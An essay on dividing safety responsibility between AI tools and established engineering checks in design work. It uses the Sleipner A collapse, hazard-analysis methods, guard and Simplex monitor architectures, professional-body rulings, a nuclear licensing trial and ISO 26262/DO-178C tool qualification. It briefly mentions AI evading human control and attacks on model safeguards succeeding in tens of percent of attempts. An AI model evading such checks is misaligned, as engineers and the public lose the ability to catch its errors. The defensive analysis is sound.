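# Dividing Safety Responsibility Between AI and Domain Engineering in AI-Assisted Design

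## How an AI's error in design work can become a physical hazard

AI-assisted design is the use of artificial intelligence to produce engineering work, including drawings, code, calculations, requirements, and the documents that argue a design is safe. At present, the AI is mostly large language models and the software agents that run on them. A mistake in this work can kill people when the product is an aircraft, a reactor or an offshore platform. Engineering fields have methods for finding the dangers in a design, some of which date from the 1950s and apply whatever tool the designer used. AI developers and their customers have newer methods for measuring how an AI system behaves, usually without reference to any particular design. How to divide the work between these two sets of methods is an open question, though parts of it predate AI, because engineers have relied on computer analysis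 for decades, sometimes too much.

### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger while its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering it into the water for a test. It sank in about 18 minutes, and all 22 people on board escaped unhurt (Lindberg, *Sleipner A GBS*). The base was a cluster of 24 large cells. The small triangular shafts where the cells met, called tricells, were open to the sea at the top, so their walls had to withstand the full pressure of the water. One of those walls failed. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

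The designers had calculated the forces in the structure using finite element analysis, in which a program treats a continuous shape as many small blocks (23,000 in this model), solves for the forces at points on each block and interpolates between them. In the area that failed, the model gave shear forces (those that tend to slide one part of a wall past the next) that were only 53% of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), which summarised the findings of the platform's operator, Statoil. The designers also used formulas from a 1977 Norwegian code that overestimated the wall's strength. The wall was meant to carry 70 metres of water with a safety factor of 1.5, so it should have held up to 105 metres. The code formulas predicted failure at 120 metres, but the wall broke at about 65.

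There is still dispute over whether the tool, its use or the review failed. Gudmestad (2019), in *Management of Challenges During the Construction of Offshore Facilities*, blames the use and the review. According to Gudmestad, the manual for the analysis program, Nastran, warned against triangular elements in highly stressed zones, but the design team, more used to another program, put them there anyway. The company in charge of independent verification proposed a separate analysis of the critical regions, but the operator turned it down to save money. Nobody did the customary check with simplified beam models either.

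Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, drew on interviews with the engineers and on internal company reports, and concluded that there was no error at all, in the sense of a broken rule. The handbook on the team's shelf allowed elements with angles up to 45 degrees out of true, and those in the tricells were out by 13 and 26 degrees. Two consultants went through the skewed elements one by one. The team then judged the ones in the tricells harmless, partly because similar elements had passed review on an earlier platform. (Wackers also puts the underestimate at 43%, where most accounts have 47%.)

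The two accounts disagree about what the program's documentation allowed, and may be describing different documents. According to both, the program did not malfunction and correctly solved the model it received. Ivar (1997), writing for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, still included among the lessons of the accident a requirement that commercial software automatically warn users about the risk of such errors. But inadequate review seems to have been the larger failure. Statoil's investigators found that internal controls should have revealed the design errors and that there had been few independent evaluations of the results. They also found that correct forces would not have saved the design, because the joint between the walls needed a separate detailed analysis that was never done.

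No AI was involved. An AI design assistant would play roughly the same role as the analysis program, but it might also choose the elements, write up the results and draft the check.

### Hazards and the methods for finding them

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a pressure vessel fitted with a relief valve that is too small. If an AI miscalculates the valve's size, the error becomes a hazard only when someone orders and installs the valve. The design usually passes through several people and checks before then, and most of the argument about responsibility concerns which errors each can reasonably be expected to catch.

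Domain safety analysis is the set of established methods an engineering field uses to find and control hazards, regardless of the design tools used. Four of these methods recur throughout the literature, and the pressure vessel can illustrate each one.

- HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, has a team apply guidewords such as "too much" or "omission" to each part of a design. "Too much pressure" leads the team to ask whether the relief valve can pass enough gas.
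- Fault tree analysis works down from a known hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The vessel bursts if the pressure controller fails and the relief valve is also too small.
- FMEA, failure modes and effects analysis, works up from the failure of a single component to its effect on the system. The valve sticks shut, and the vessel loses its protection.
- STPA, system-theoretic process analysis, treats accidents as failures of control and looks for actions that are unsafe in some circumstances even if every component works. An operator closes the outlet, as the shutdown procedure requires, while the feed pump is still running.

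A HAZOP team that asks about excess pressure will check the relief valve whether a junior engineer or a language model sized it, which makes these methods very attractive for AI-assisted work. But they depend on the information the team has. If the data sheet overstates the valve's capacity, the team will conclude that the valve is adequate and move on.

The results usually go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Evidence about the AI itself (its error rates, behaviour, version control and limits of use) is called AI-specific assurance. Experts disagree about whether a safety case for a pressure vessel needs any of this evidence.

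### Where in the system the AI sits

Much of the standards work on AI and safety concerns AI that operates in the finished product. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI. AI can be part of a safety function, which brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, such as a camera system that stops a press when it detects a hand. AI can also control equipment that has conventional safeguards around it, such as a hard-wired limiter that caps a robot's speed. Or engineers can use AI to design and develop a safety function that may contain no AI when it runs. AI in design and development is the subject here.

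The technical report also defines usage levels. Levels A1 and A2 in ISO/IEC (2024) cover AI that runs in the system during operation, and levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a German commentary on the draft, observed that the scheme treats use in development as less critical than use inside a safety function, and objected that it ignores the actual risk from the system as a whole. Sleipner A tends to support the objection, since its analysis program ran only during development.

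The technical report also covers less than the safety standards on which it builds. Those standards recognise three steps for reducing risk, in order of priority: inherently safe design, guards and protective devices, and information for users. The technical report offers methods only for the second. The thickness of a concrete wall belongs to inherently safe design, so an AI that sized such a wall would fall outside the report, although the engineering problem is much the same. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, a planned successor will extend the wording to cover AI that helps to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions. Verification is a significant addition because AI would then help carry out safety checks as well as being subject to them.

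### Five routes from an AI's output to a hazard

The simplest way an AI's error can become a hazard is through a wrong value in the design. In June 2025 IStructE, the British Institution of Structural Engineers, listed arithmetic mistakes in long calculations and misapplied units among the weaknesses of language models. GPT-4 wrote the list and the Institution checked it. STRUCTURE magazine's *AI vs Hand Calculations* tested ChatGPT on five structural problems. Its answers were sometimes right and often wrong, even when it repeated a problem it had already solved. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, and error rates of this kind go out of date quickly. Wrong values also occur without AI. CROSS (2026), a reporting scheme for structural safety, described structural analysis software that had incorrect properties for a steel section. Domain engineers would be expected to catch a wrong value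 by recalculating it in a different way. Collins and colleagues conclude from Sleipner A that simple hand calculations can nearly always recover the most important design parameters, and that engineers should always do them.

Omissions are harder to catch because everything the reviewer reads may be correct. Suppose an AI drafts the list of hazards for a chemical plant and leaves out reverse flow through a pump. AI-specific assurance can estimate how often a model omits hazards across a set of test plants, which helps reviewers decide how hard to look, but it cannot identify what is missing from this list. Here too one would expect the domain side to catch the omission, since HAZOP guidewords exist to make a team consider things nobody wrote down. The guidewords are much less effective if the team uses the AI's list to decide what to discuss.

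An AI may also misread a requirement. A platform like Sleipner A sits about 20 metres deeper in the water while it receives its deck than it does in operation, so its walls face the highest pressure during installation. An AI that took "operating depth" literally could calculate everything correctly and still design walls too weak to survive installation. The design would also pass any automatic check written for operating depth. The difference between what a requirement means and what its checkable version, or formalization, tests is called the specification gap. The domain side would have to close this gap, because only people who know how the structure is built and installed know what the requirement was meant to cover. The tool's supplier can help by having the tool list its assumptions. But the supplier never sees the project, and the engineer who wrote the requirement probably thought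 it was clear, so these safeguards are weaker than they appear.

False evidence can create a hazard indirectly, by removing the reason to check a design again. IStructE's list includes fake formulae and non-existent clauses, and a report of a test that nobody ran would be another example. Responsibility for catching false evidence would naturally be split. As part of AI-specific assurance, a tool vendor can make sure that every citation leads to a real document and that a log records which analyses the tool actually ran. An engineer or independent assessor would judge whether a real clause supports the claim it is cited for. How often false evidence causes harm is unknown. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) reports a survey in which 20% of workers said they had witnessed an adverse outcome associated with an error in an AI-written safety document. The survey came from a vendor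 of safety products, relies on workers' memories and explanations, and concerns workplace procedures more than design. It is better evidence that people use such documents than of how often the documents cause accidents.

Finally, a design tool can let an error through by narrowing what reviewers check. At Sleipner A, the software checked several thousand locations for several hundred load cases, far more than any team could review, and selected the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. It did not select the ends of the tricell walls, because the analysis had underestimated the force there and overestimated the strength. The same two errors had made the walls weak. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Wackers adds that the printed report showed only a selection of cases, while much of the output passed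 as data files straight into the next program. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept an automated system's output and overlook what it missed.

It is not obvious which side should catch this. Tests of an AI model normally leave out the person who will read its output, and domain safety analysts tend to assume that the reviewers are looking in the right places. The best protection is probably an engineer with their own expectation of the result, which can contradict the program's output because it does not come from the program. Ramsay Maunder Associates' *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise based on the Sleipner analysis, notes that an engineer can often predict from experience where the critical sections will be.

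### Safety of the model and safety of the system

Specialists in AI and specialists in engineering use the word "safety" for different work, which causes some of the difficulty. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the two kinds upstream and downstream. Upstream safety concerns a model's general capabilities, independent of any application, such as whether it could evade human control or help someone make a weapon. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use. In the paper's example of a humanoid robot, the main precautions in a care home might be limits on grip force and high-integrity control software, whereas in a factory the most important might be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before maintenance starts.

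The methods differ accordingly. Downstream analysts trace causes and effects between faults and hazards, and reduce risk mainly through system architecture, using redundant and diverse components so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. Upstream teams test what a model can do, have experts attack it, then refine it and add safeguards. The results are difficult to compare. McDermid and colleagues note that a downstream target might be at most one unsafe failure per million hours of operation, while attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeeded at rates in the tens of percent. Those rates seem far from acceptable, though they add that this depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely lack. Similarly, a design assistant's 2% error rate in sizing valves would be less dangerous if a second engineer recalculated every valve.

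They propose connecting upstream testing with downstream analysis. Upstream testing would identify general ways in which models go wrong, which they tentatively call deviation classes. Downstream analysts would then use these much as a HAZOP team uses guidewords, asking how each could show up in their own system. One such class is distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in the training data. For example, an analyst might ask whether the differences between French and German road signs could lead a self-driving car into danger. They present this as a research programme and admit that the idea is speculative. They also warn that two "different" models with the same training data will probably have similar limitations, so using one to guard the other may achieve little. They conclude that downstream safety is still relevant to general-purpose AI but has to adapt, partly because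 analysts do most of it by hand, which will not work at the scale and pace of the new models.

The argument deals mainly with AI in operating products and needs some adjustment for AI used in design. Unlike a self-driving car's mistake, which directly affects how the car drives, a design assistant's mistake has to get past engineers before it can cause harm. This gives domain engineers more chances to stop it, but also more occasions to assume that someone else has checked.

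At least six parties may be involved. The model developer trains the general-purpose model, and a tool vendor turns it into an engineering product. The integrator combines parts or tools from suppliers into the final system and makes its safety case. A responsible engineer, usually at the integrator or a design firm working for it, approves each deliverable and answers for it. An assessor examines the safety case independently, and a regulator decides whether the system may operate. The developer knows how the model was trained and the responsible engineer knows the pressure vessel, but neither has the other's knowledge. Regulators have a similar problem. McDermid and colleagues point out that a maritime authority has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to deal with AI risks beyond shipping, and they suggest that national AI regulators could share their knowledge with domain regulators.

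The Sleipner A design had passed through a builder, an engineering firm, a verifier and an operator. According to Wackers, lawyers decided early on to direct the liability claim at the builder, Norwegian Contractors, and leave out its subcontractors. In 1996 Norwegian Contractors and its owner, Aker, paid 340 million kroner to settle with the insurers and two self-insured partners, without admitting liability.

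## The view that the engineering domain's own checks should carry the burden

A wall that is too thin will fail whether a graduate, an analysis program or a language model worked out its thickness. Many engineers therefore think AI changes little about how to keep a design safe. On this view, an AI's output is an unchecked draft that must meet the same standard as any other draft. If every draft is held to that standard, the AI's error rate mainly affects the cost of rework.

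The view also has practical appeal. Engineering fields already have codes, regulators and licensed individuals to hold a draft to the standard, whereas AI-specific assurance goes out of date quickly because test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. If an engineer has recalculated a relief valve by hand, the calculation still holds after the vendor updates the model.

### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

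The argument is most developed for AI that controls machinery. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (2025), Winther and Fredriksen of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology distinguish between requiring an AI to be safe and using an AI safely. They worry that researchers focus too much on making the AI itself safe.

Winther and Fredriksen start with the limits of testing. An engineer who knows nothing about an AI's inner workings can only run it and count failures, which takes far too long when failures are rare. To be 95% confident that a controller fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a team would have to test it for about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or roughly 340 years on a single machine. They conclude that any strong claim about the AI itself requires knowledge of its inner workings or control over them. Developers would then have to choose simpler kinds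 of AI, restrict how the model learns, or discard any output that breaks a set of rules, even if it is a clever solution. Requiring the AI itself to be safe could therefore remove much of the ability that makes it useful.

Instead, they propose designing the system so that safety does not depend on the AI. In a modern car, adaptive cruise control keeps a comfortable distance from the vehicle ahead, while a separate collision-avoidance function brakes in an emergency. If AI runs the cruise control and misjudges the gap, the collision avoidance, which can work with radar and simple rules, still stops the car. The AI's fault then causes a jerky ride, which is a reliability problem rather than a safety problem, and reliability usually requires much less rigorous evidence than safety. Winther and Fredriksen also suggest that a car could keep its lane without AI by following an antenna cable buried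 in the road, an example of how avoiding AI can be expensive.

How much engineers must show depends on whether the system already has a safety function independent of its control system, such as the trip system that shuts down a reactor. If it does, they can add an AI controller and a monitor that decides in every control cycle whether the AI or the old control logic gives the commands. The safety argument then needs only one new claim, that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function. Without an independent safety function, they must show that the monitor will detect trouble and hand over in time, that the old logic can avoid the unsafe state from there, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can disable the old logic. Winther and Fredriksen think this is often feasible, but not where the process changes state faster than the monitor can switch.

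Their paper does not cover AI used in design or how people interact with AI, but the distinction still applies fairly well. Suppose an AI designs the pressure controller for a vessel and an engineer sizes the relief valve separately. A bad controller will make the valve open too often, which is expensive but seldom dangerous. If the AI sizes the relief valve, it is designing the safety function, and only the check on the design can catch its error before it leads to an accident. The same tool's work can therefore need much more thorough review on one drawing than on another.

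### How a strong check can make up for a weak component

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue more generally in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that if engineers can obtain only weak assurance for one component, the architecture must include another that compensates for it. They object to calling adjustments to the AI model mitigation, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. They have worked on critical systems for decades and were among the first to propose structured safety cases.

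One way to compensate is a guard, a simple and strongly assured mechanism that checks what the component does. Guards suit tasks where a result is hard to construct but easy to check. A protection system can keep a reactor core within safe bounds using a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow, without a detailed model of the core. In design work, routing pipes through a crowded engine room may take weeks, but a program can check in minutes whether any two pipes collide. Another way is to build a diverse second version, independently of the original, and compare the results. Bloomfield and Rushby have less faith in this approach. They expect it to improve safety, probably by a lot, but nobody can say by how much in a given case, because engineers cannot simply assume that the two versions fail independently.

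Relying on the check is attractive because improving it can greatly reduce the risk without anyone having to understand the AI. The chance that a wrong valve size reaches the plant is the chance that the AI gets it wrong multiplied by the chance that the check misses the error. If, hypothetically, the AI gets 2% of valves wrong and the check finds 95% of those errors, the result is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one valve in a thousand. Halving the AI's error rate would halve this figure, while a check that found 99.5% of the errors would cut it to a tenth. But the 95% has to be measured on the kinds of errors the AI makes, so a firm that had tested its checkers only on graduates' mistakes would not know it.

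The idea is older than language models. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice language models give in industrial plants, traces it to "Simplex" control architectures, in which an advanced controller that is hard to verify may run only while a trusted module can keep the system safe or hand control to a verified fallback. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) applies the idea to design by treating the AI as an untrusted generator whose work enters the project only if it passes a sound check.

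Design work has a clear advantage over control because a reviewer can hold back a drawing for a month, while a monitor on a running machine may have milliseconds to act. It also has a disadvantage that the literature on guards rarely discusses, and I think this matters more than the advantage for large projects.

Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation points to the same weakness. They say that no modern aircraft has crashed because its developers failed to verify that the software met its safety requirements. They attribute all the accidents to faulty requirements, in which a hazard had been missed or misjudged. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers had not dealt with the hazards of a single faulty sensor in the flight-control function MCAS. So the domain has an excellent record of checking work against requirements but a noticeably worse record of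 getting the requirements right. Its checks are therefore strongest when an AI writes code to a good requirement and weakest when an AI drafts the list of hazards.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, urge engineers to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI" and to build systems that use AI safely. They concede that correctness is hard to specify and check when people use a general-purpose language model for tasks such as programming or research. They also accept that some checkers will have to use AI, and say these should be diverse from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. Demonstrating that reliability would still require AI-specific assurance, but of the checker instead of the AI that produces the design.

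### What engineering bodies require

In the professions, the responsible engineer is expected to make sure a design is safe. Many countries require a licensed or chartered engineer to approve certain designs, often with a personal seal, and engineering bodies have mostly responded to AI by confirming this duty. *Policy Statement 573* (2024), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, holds that the engineer must keep responsibility because AI cannot be held accountable or replace professional judgement. Cortis, Edman and colleagues (2026) take the same position in *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, written for Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering associations. They regard sign-off as personal and advise engineers to treat AI output like any other external input. They recommend only a basic check when AI tidies up the text of a report, but formal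 verification and validation, traceability to source data and an independent review when its output influences design decisions or safety-critical elements.

The most detailed ruling, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, comes from the Board of Ethical Review of the American National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). It concerns an environmental engineer whose mentor, who usually reviewed the engineer's reports, had retired. The engineer used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and then to draft plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against professional journals but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

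The Board objected to the engineer's review of the plans, since AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. It did not object to the use of AI for the plans. The Board also found that the engineer had not been in "responsible charge", which NSPE defines as active engagement in the engineering from conception to completion. An engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them does not meet this definition.

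NSPE's definition is stricter than the guard argument, in which a guard's designer has no reason to care how a drawing was made if the check is sound. Under NSPE's definition, an engineer who asks a tool for a complete set of plans and then checks every line may still fall short. The Board compares the proper use of AI to supervising an intern, where the engineer sets guidelines and constraints beforehand and challenges the answers. This helps safety because an engineer who set the constraints has some idea of what the answer should look like and is more likely to notice what is missing.

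The Board also concluded that the engineer had no ethical duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, although it favoured openness. This fits the view that only the finished work matters. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models*, by contrast, takes account of how the work was produced. It advises checkers to treat a language model's work as they would a graduate's, and strongly discourages firms from using language models as independent checkers. For the more demanding categories of check on British road and bridge designs, it says the designer should record which model they used. The checker should then avoid any tool built on the same model, including company tools that are wrappers around it, because both may miss the same errors.

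Other statements are more general. In February 2026 the Engineering Council (2026) and the Royal Academy of Engineering, citing AI as a reason, added a fifth principle to their ethical code for British engineers, on responsibility for the future of technology, society and the environment. HPAC Engineering's *ACEC Research* reports the American Council of Engineering Companies' finding that AI does not reduce the engineer's professional responsibility. NSPE goes further in a position statement, asking that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would put duties on the AI's developers as well as on the engineer who seals the drawing, though it is debatable whether a drafting assistant's impact is "direct".

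### The Energy Department's licensing test

The best-known recent trial of this approach involved paperwork for a nuclear reactor. A US developer can build a demonstration reactor under the authority of the Department of Energy, but deploying it commercially requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which calls for different documents. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas-cooled reactor into the form of an NRC application. Gordian generated the 208-page document in one day, while a team of people typically needs four to six weeks. The Department described the method as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate".

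Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes the test in more detail. The tool produced chapter 5 of an application. Its main inputs were three safety documents written by specialists, and it could also use NRC records and federal regulations. It retrieved passages from these sources and cited them in its text, which reduces the risk that it makes things up. Experts had also written instructions for each step, covering what each section must contain, how the regulations apply to it and how the tool should check its own work. Experts therefore supplied a good deal of domain knowledge before the AI wrote anything.

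A specialist then reviewed the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure. A spokesperson told Nuclear News that the specialist found it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue. Supporters of this view would ask roughly the same of an AI, that it produce a draft about as good as a human first draft, which then goes through the usual process. The tool also flagged gaps and inconsistencies in its sources, which could help reviewers.

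It had trouble telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges. If a vessel normally runs at 40 to 60 bar and must never exceed 80, a document that gives 80 as the top of the operating range removes the margin between normal operation and danger. The sentence would read well, and the number would appear in a genuine source. A reviewer who knows the plant should catch this error, and people evidently caught some cases in the test.

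Nobody has published how many errors the review missed. The announcement and the Nuclear News article don't report how many errors were found, how that compares with a human draft, or how long the specialist's review took. The one day covers only generating the draft, so the time saved across the whole job is unknown. The test involved one chapter, one reviewing specialist and openly available documents, and the tool was not preparing an application for a real plant. The test is decent evidence that AI can produce a usable first draft quickly, but it provides very little about whether review makes such a draft safe to rely on. At the time of the announcement, the team was still developing a rubric to grade the tool's performance.

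The team also plans a "reviewing agent" to evaluate AI-generated documents against NRC guidance. The agent may catch errors that specialists would miss if it adds to their review, but if it takes over part of that review, it becomes part of the guard, and Bloomfield and Rushby's conditions apply to it. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* quotes an NRC technology official saying that experts are "always validating" AI outputs, but that describes an intention more than a measured result. Guerra and Khlaaf are among those who criticise the use of AI in nuclear licensing and want much less of it.

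### What US nuclear plants and designers use AI for

Operating nuclear plants mostly use generative AI to find documents. In November 2024 the startup Atomic Canyon announced the installation of its Neutron tool at Diablo Canyon in California, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory calls the first US nuclear plant to use generative AI. According to Communications of the ACM, the plant's owner, PG&E, wanted to cut document searches from hours to seconds. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon and three industry organisations made a related assistant, NIVA, available to plants across the country. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the organisations helped develop and validate it. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* lists Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, among the early adopters in a six-month pilot. One part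 of NIVA answers questions using regulations and industry guidance, and another finds records of relevant events at other plants. A troubleshooting assistant is in development.

Search is probably the least risky use, but it fits the guard argument poorly. An engineer can open a cited record and see whether it supports the answer, but has to repeat the search by other means to find out whether the tool missed a record. Checking for omissions is about as much work as the original task, so the condition that makes guards effective does not hold.

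Reactor designers use AI for more than search. NuScale Power (2026), which designs small modular reactors, is deploying AI for its engineering and knowledge-management staff, and reports that an initial trial cut the time to find information by up to 80%. *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (Cowboy State Daily, 2026) reports that Bill Gates, the founder of TerraPower, said in October 2026 that the company was using AI to check plans and designs for its Natrium reactor in Wyoming. If engineers still do all the checks they did before, adding an AI check can hardly make the design less safe, unless it makes them less careful.

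Scientists who spoke to Cowboy State Daily described nearly the same view. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory, who uses AI to draft regulatory and safety documents, thinks it can get an expert perhaps 70 to 90% of the way, after which the expert has to examine the work and is responsible for it. Laura de Sousa Oliveira of the University of Wyoming leads a project in which a language model will link established programs that calculate how heat moves through nuclear fuel, rather than invent its own methods. Her group tests its AI tools on calculations with known answers before trusting them. These tests are a modest form of AI-specific assurance, and they suggest that people who rely on domain checks in practice also want some evidence about the tool.

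### Whether the checks can find the errors, and whether people do them

The view assumes that the domain's checks can find an AI's errors. This is often reasonable for wrong values, but less so for missing hazards and misread requirements, which the domain had trouble with before AI arrived. The advice to treat AI like a graduate also overlooks that a struggling graduate will often ask for help, which tells the reviewer where to look. The Institution of Structural Engineers warns that language models are overconfident and unlikely to ask. Reviewers may therefore have to examine the whole document with equal suspicion, which is slower than reviewing a colleague's work.

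The view also assumes that people carry out the checks in full. The operator of Sleipner A turned one down to save money, long before AI could put pressure on the schedule. AI speeds up drafting but not checking. A specialist who reads ten pages an hour needs about 21 working hours for a 208-page chapter, so a tool that writes one in a day produces text faster than the specialist can review it. A manager could hire more reviewers, accept a queue or let people read faster. Reading faster has no immediate drawback and leaves the same signature on the document. Experiments are needed to establish how well reviewers perform under these conditions, because a rule that makes the engineer responsible does not settle that question.

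Firms also have to train future reviewers. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* proposes that a senior engineer review AI-produced designs to control errors, but warns that firms may deskill younger engineers by giving AI the tasks that graduates used to do. It suggests keeping the tools from the most junior staff until they have shown they understand the process themselves. De Sousa Oliveira feels the same about students still learning the calculations. A firm that follows this advice gives up part of the time AI would save with each new recruit, possibly for years, so that someone can check the drafts later.

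## The view that the AI must be qualified like any other engineering tool

Engineers write software for a car's brakes in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine code, which they rarely read. A fault in the compiler could introduce an error into the brakes that no engineer wrote, so safety standards require companies to establish how far they can rely on such a tool without checking all its output. The formal process for establishing this for a development tool is called tool qualification. Specialists in this process tend to see an AI that writes code or tests as one more tool, which companies can handle with rules they already know.

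The rules exist because checks on an engineer's own work don't always cover what the tool produces. *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) reports that tests which exercise all the conditions in a program's C source may exercise only 50 to 80% of those in the machine code. In one example, a single test covers every line of a short loop. When the compiler optimises the loop for speed, it adds separate branches for different inputs, and the test never enters some of them. An engineer could check the machine code by hand, but that would take so long that using the compiler would save little time.

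The European railway standard EN 50128, which Bagnara quotes, lets engineers justify a tool's output with the same steps they would apply to manual work. This is essentially the position of those who want to rely on the domain's own checks. Supporters of qualification accept it, but object when someone wants to skip some of the steps.

### How carmakers classify a tool

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers assess each use of a tool in two ways. Tool impact (TI) is whether an error in the tool could put a safety-relevant error into the product or cause the team to miss one. Tool error detection (TD) is how likely the other steps in the project are to prevent or catch such an error. Together, the two assessments determine the tool confidence level (TCL), according to itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*.

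| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that other steps prevent or catch it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No (TI1) | Any | TCL1 |
| Yes (TI2) | High (TD1) | TCL1 |
| Yes (TI2) | Medium (TD2) | TCL2 |
| Yes (TI2) | Low or unknown (TD3) | TCL3 |

The tool confidence level (TCL) indicates how much confidence a project needs in a tool, from little at TCL1 to a lot at TCL3. Validas, a German tool qualification company, warns its customers that TCL1 is not a better grade. Under TCL1, engineers must distrust the tool and verify everything it produces, which can cost more than qualifying it.

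At TCL1 a tool needs no qualification. At TCL2 and TCL3, the company can use four methods: documented experience from earlier use, evaluation of how the developer built the tool, validation by testing the tool for its intended use, and development of the tool to a safety standard. The choice depends partly on how dangerous a failure of the product would be, which ISO 26262 grades from ASIL A to ASIL D. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, the standard recommends validation and development to a safety standard more strongly than the other two methods.

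The classification depends on tool impact, which is based on whether an error is possible, and error detection, which depends on the rest of the project. The same tool can therefore have different levels in two departments of one company. How often the tool makes mistakes does not directly affect its classification.

### The same AI under thorough and light checking

Suppose a carmaker has a language model write the function that converts brake pedal position into brake pressure. A fault could leave the car unable to stop, so the function is ASIL D. The model can introduce an error, which makes its tool impact TI2.

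At first, the company verifies the code in full. Engineers who have not used the model write tests from the requirements, and another engineer reads the code line by line. A qualified program checks the code against coding rules, and the team runs it on the real control unit, including with simulated sensor faults. The company can argue with high confidence that these steps would catch a coding error, so detection is TD1 and the model is TCL1. This classification does not depend on the model's error rate or on which model was used.

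A year later, the code has caused little trouble and the schedule has slipped. The model now writes the tests as well as the code, and one engineer skims both. If the model gets wrong what should happen when the driver releases the pedal halfway, it may put the same error into the function and the test, and the test will pass. Nobody has evidence that the engineer would notice. Detection is now "low or unknown", which is TD3, and this makes the model TCL3. The company has to qualify it for ASIL D work, although the model has not changed.

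A tool must be qualified before engineers can stop checking its output. The aviation standard DO-178C makes this requirement explicit. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the standard's requirement that a qualified tool provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the processes it replaces.

A rough calculation shows how much work qualification can take, though ISO 26262 does not use numbers in this way. Suppose the project has 500 functions, the model gets 2% of them wrong, and full verification finds 99% of the errors. That leaves 500 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.1 faulty functions on average. If the light review finds only 60%, four faulty functions remain. To get back to 0.1 with the light review, the model's error rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.05%, a fortyfold improvement. To show with 95% confidence that the model is that good, the company would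 have to fully verify about 6,000 representative functions, twelve times as many as the project has, and find no errors. Qualifying the model this way would not make sense for one project, but it might for a company with thirty such projects.

itemis recommends looking at the surrounding process before qualifying anything, because independent reviews and tests later in the project may already bring the tool down to TCL1. This is sensible advice, but it puts a lot of weight on the TD rating. A team under pressure can describe its review as thorough when people are skimming, and the AI will stay at TCL1 on paper. Bagnara lists a confirmation review by an independent party among the steps of the process, which should help if that party watches how the reviews actually happen. *The Competence Shadow* raises a different problem, that qualifying a tool misses its effects on the people who review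 its output.

### Aircraft and industrial plants

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 20-115D* (2017) refers developers of aircraft software to DO-178C and a companion document on tools, DO-330. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output. A tool that the team does not use to show compliance needs no qualification, so an engineer can ask a language model to explain an algorithm without qualifying the model.

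The five tool qualification levels (TQLs) are numbered the other way, with TQL-1 the most demanding. A tool's level depends on what it does and on the grade of the software being developed, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effect would be minor. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, reproduces the criteria from DO-178C.

| What the tool could do | A | B | C | D |
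|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, where the team also uses its results to drop or reduce other processes | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, without that further reliance | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For the most critical software, a tool that writes code needs TQL-1 if nobody verifies the code, while a tool that checks code needs at most TQL-4, a much less demanding level. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* notes that DO-330 resembles DO-178 because DO-178 was its starting point. A TQL-1 code generator therefore needs a development process much like that of the flight software it writes.

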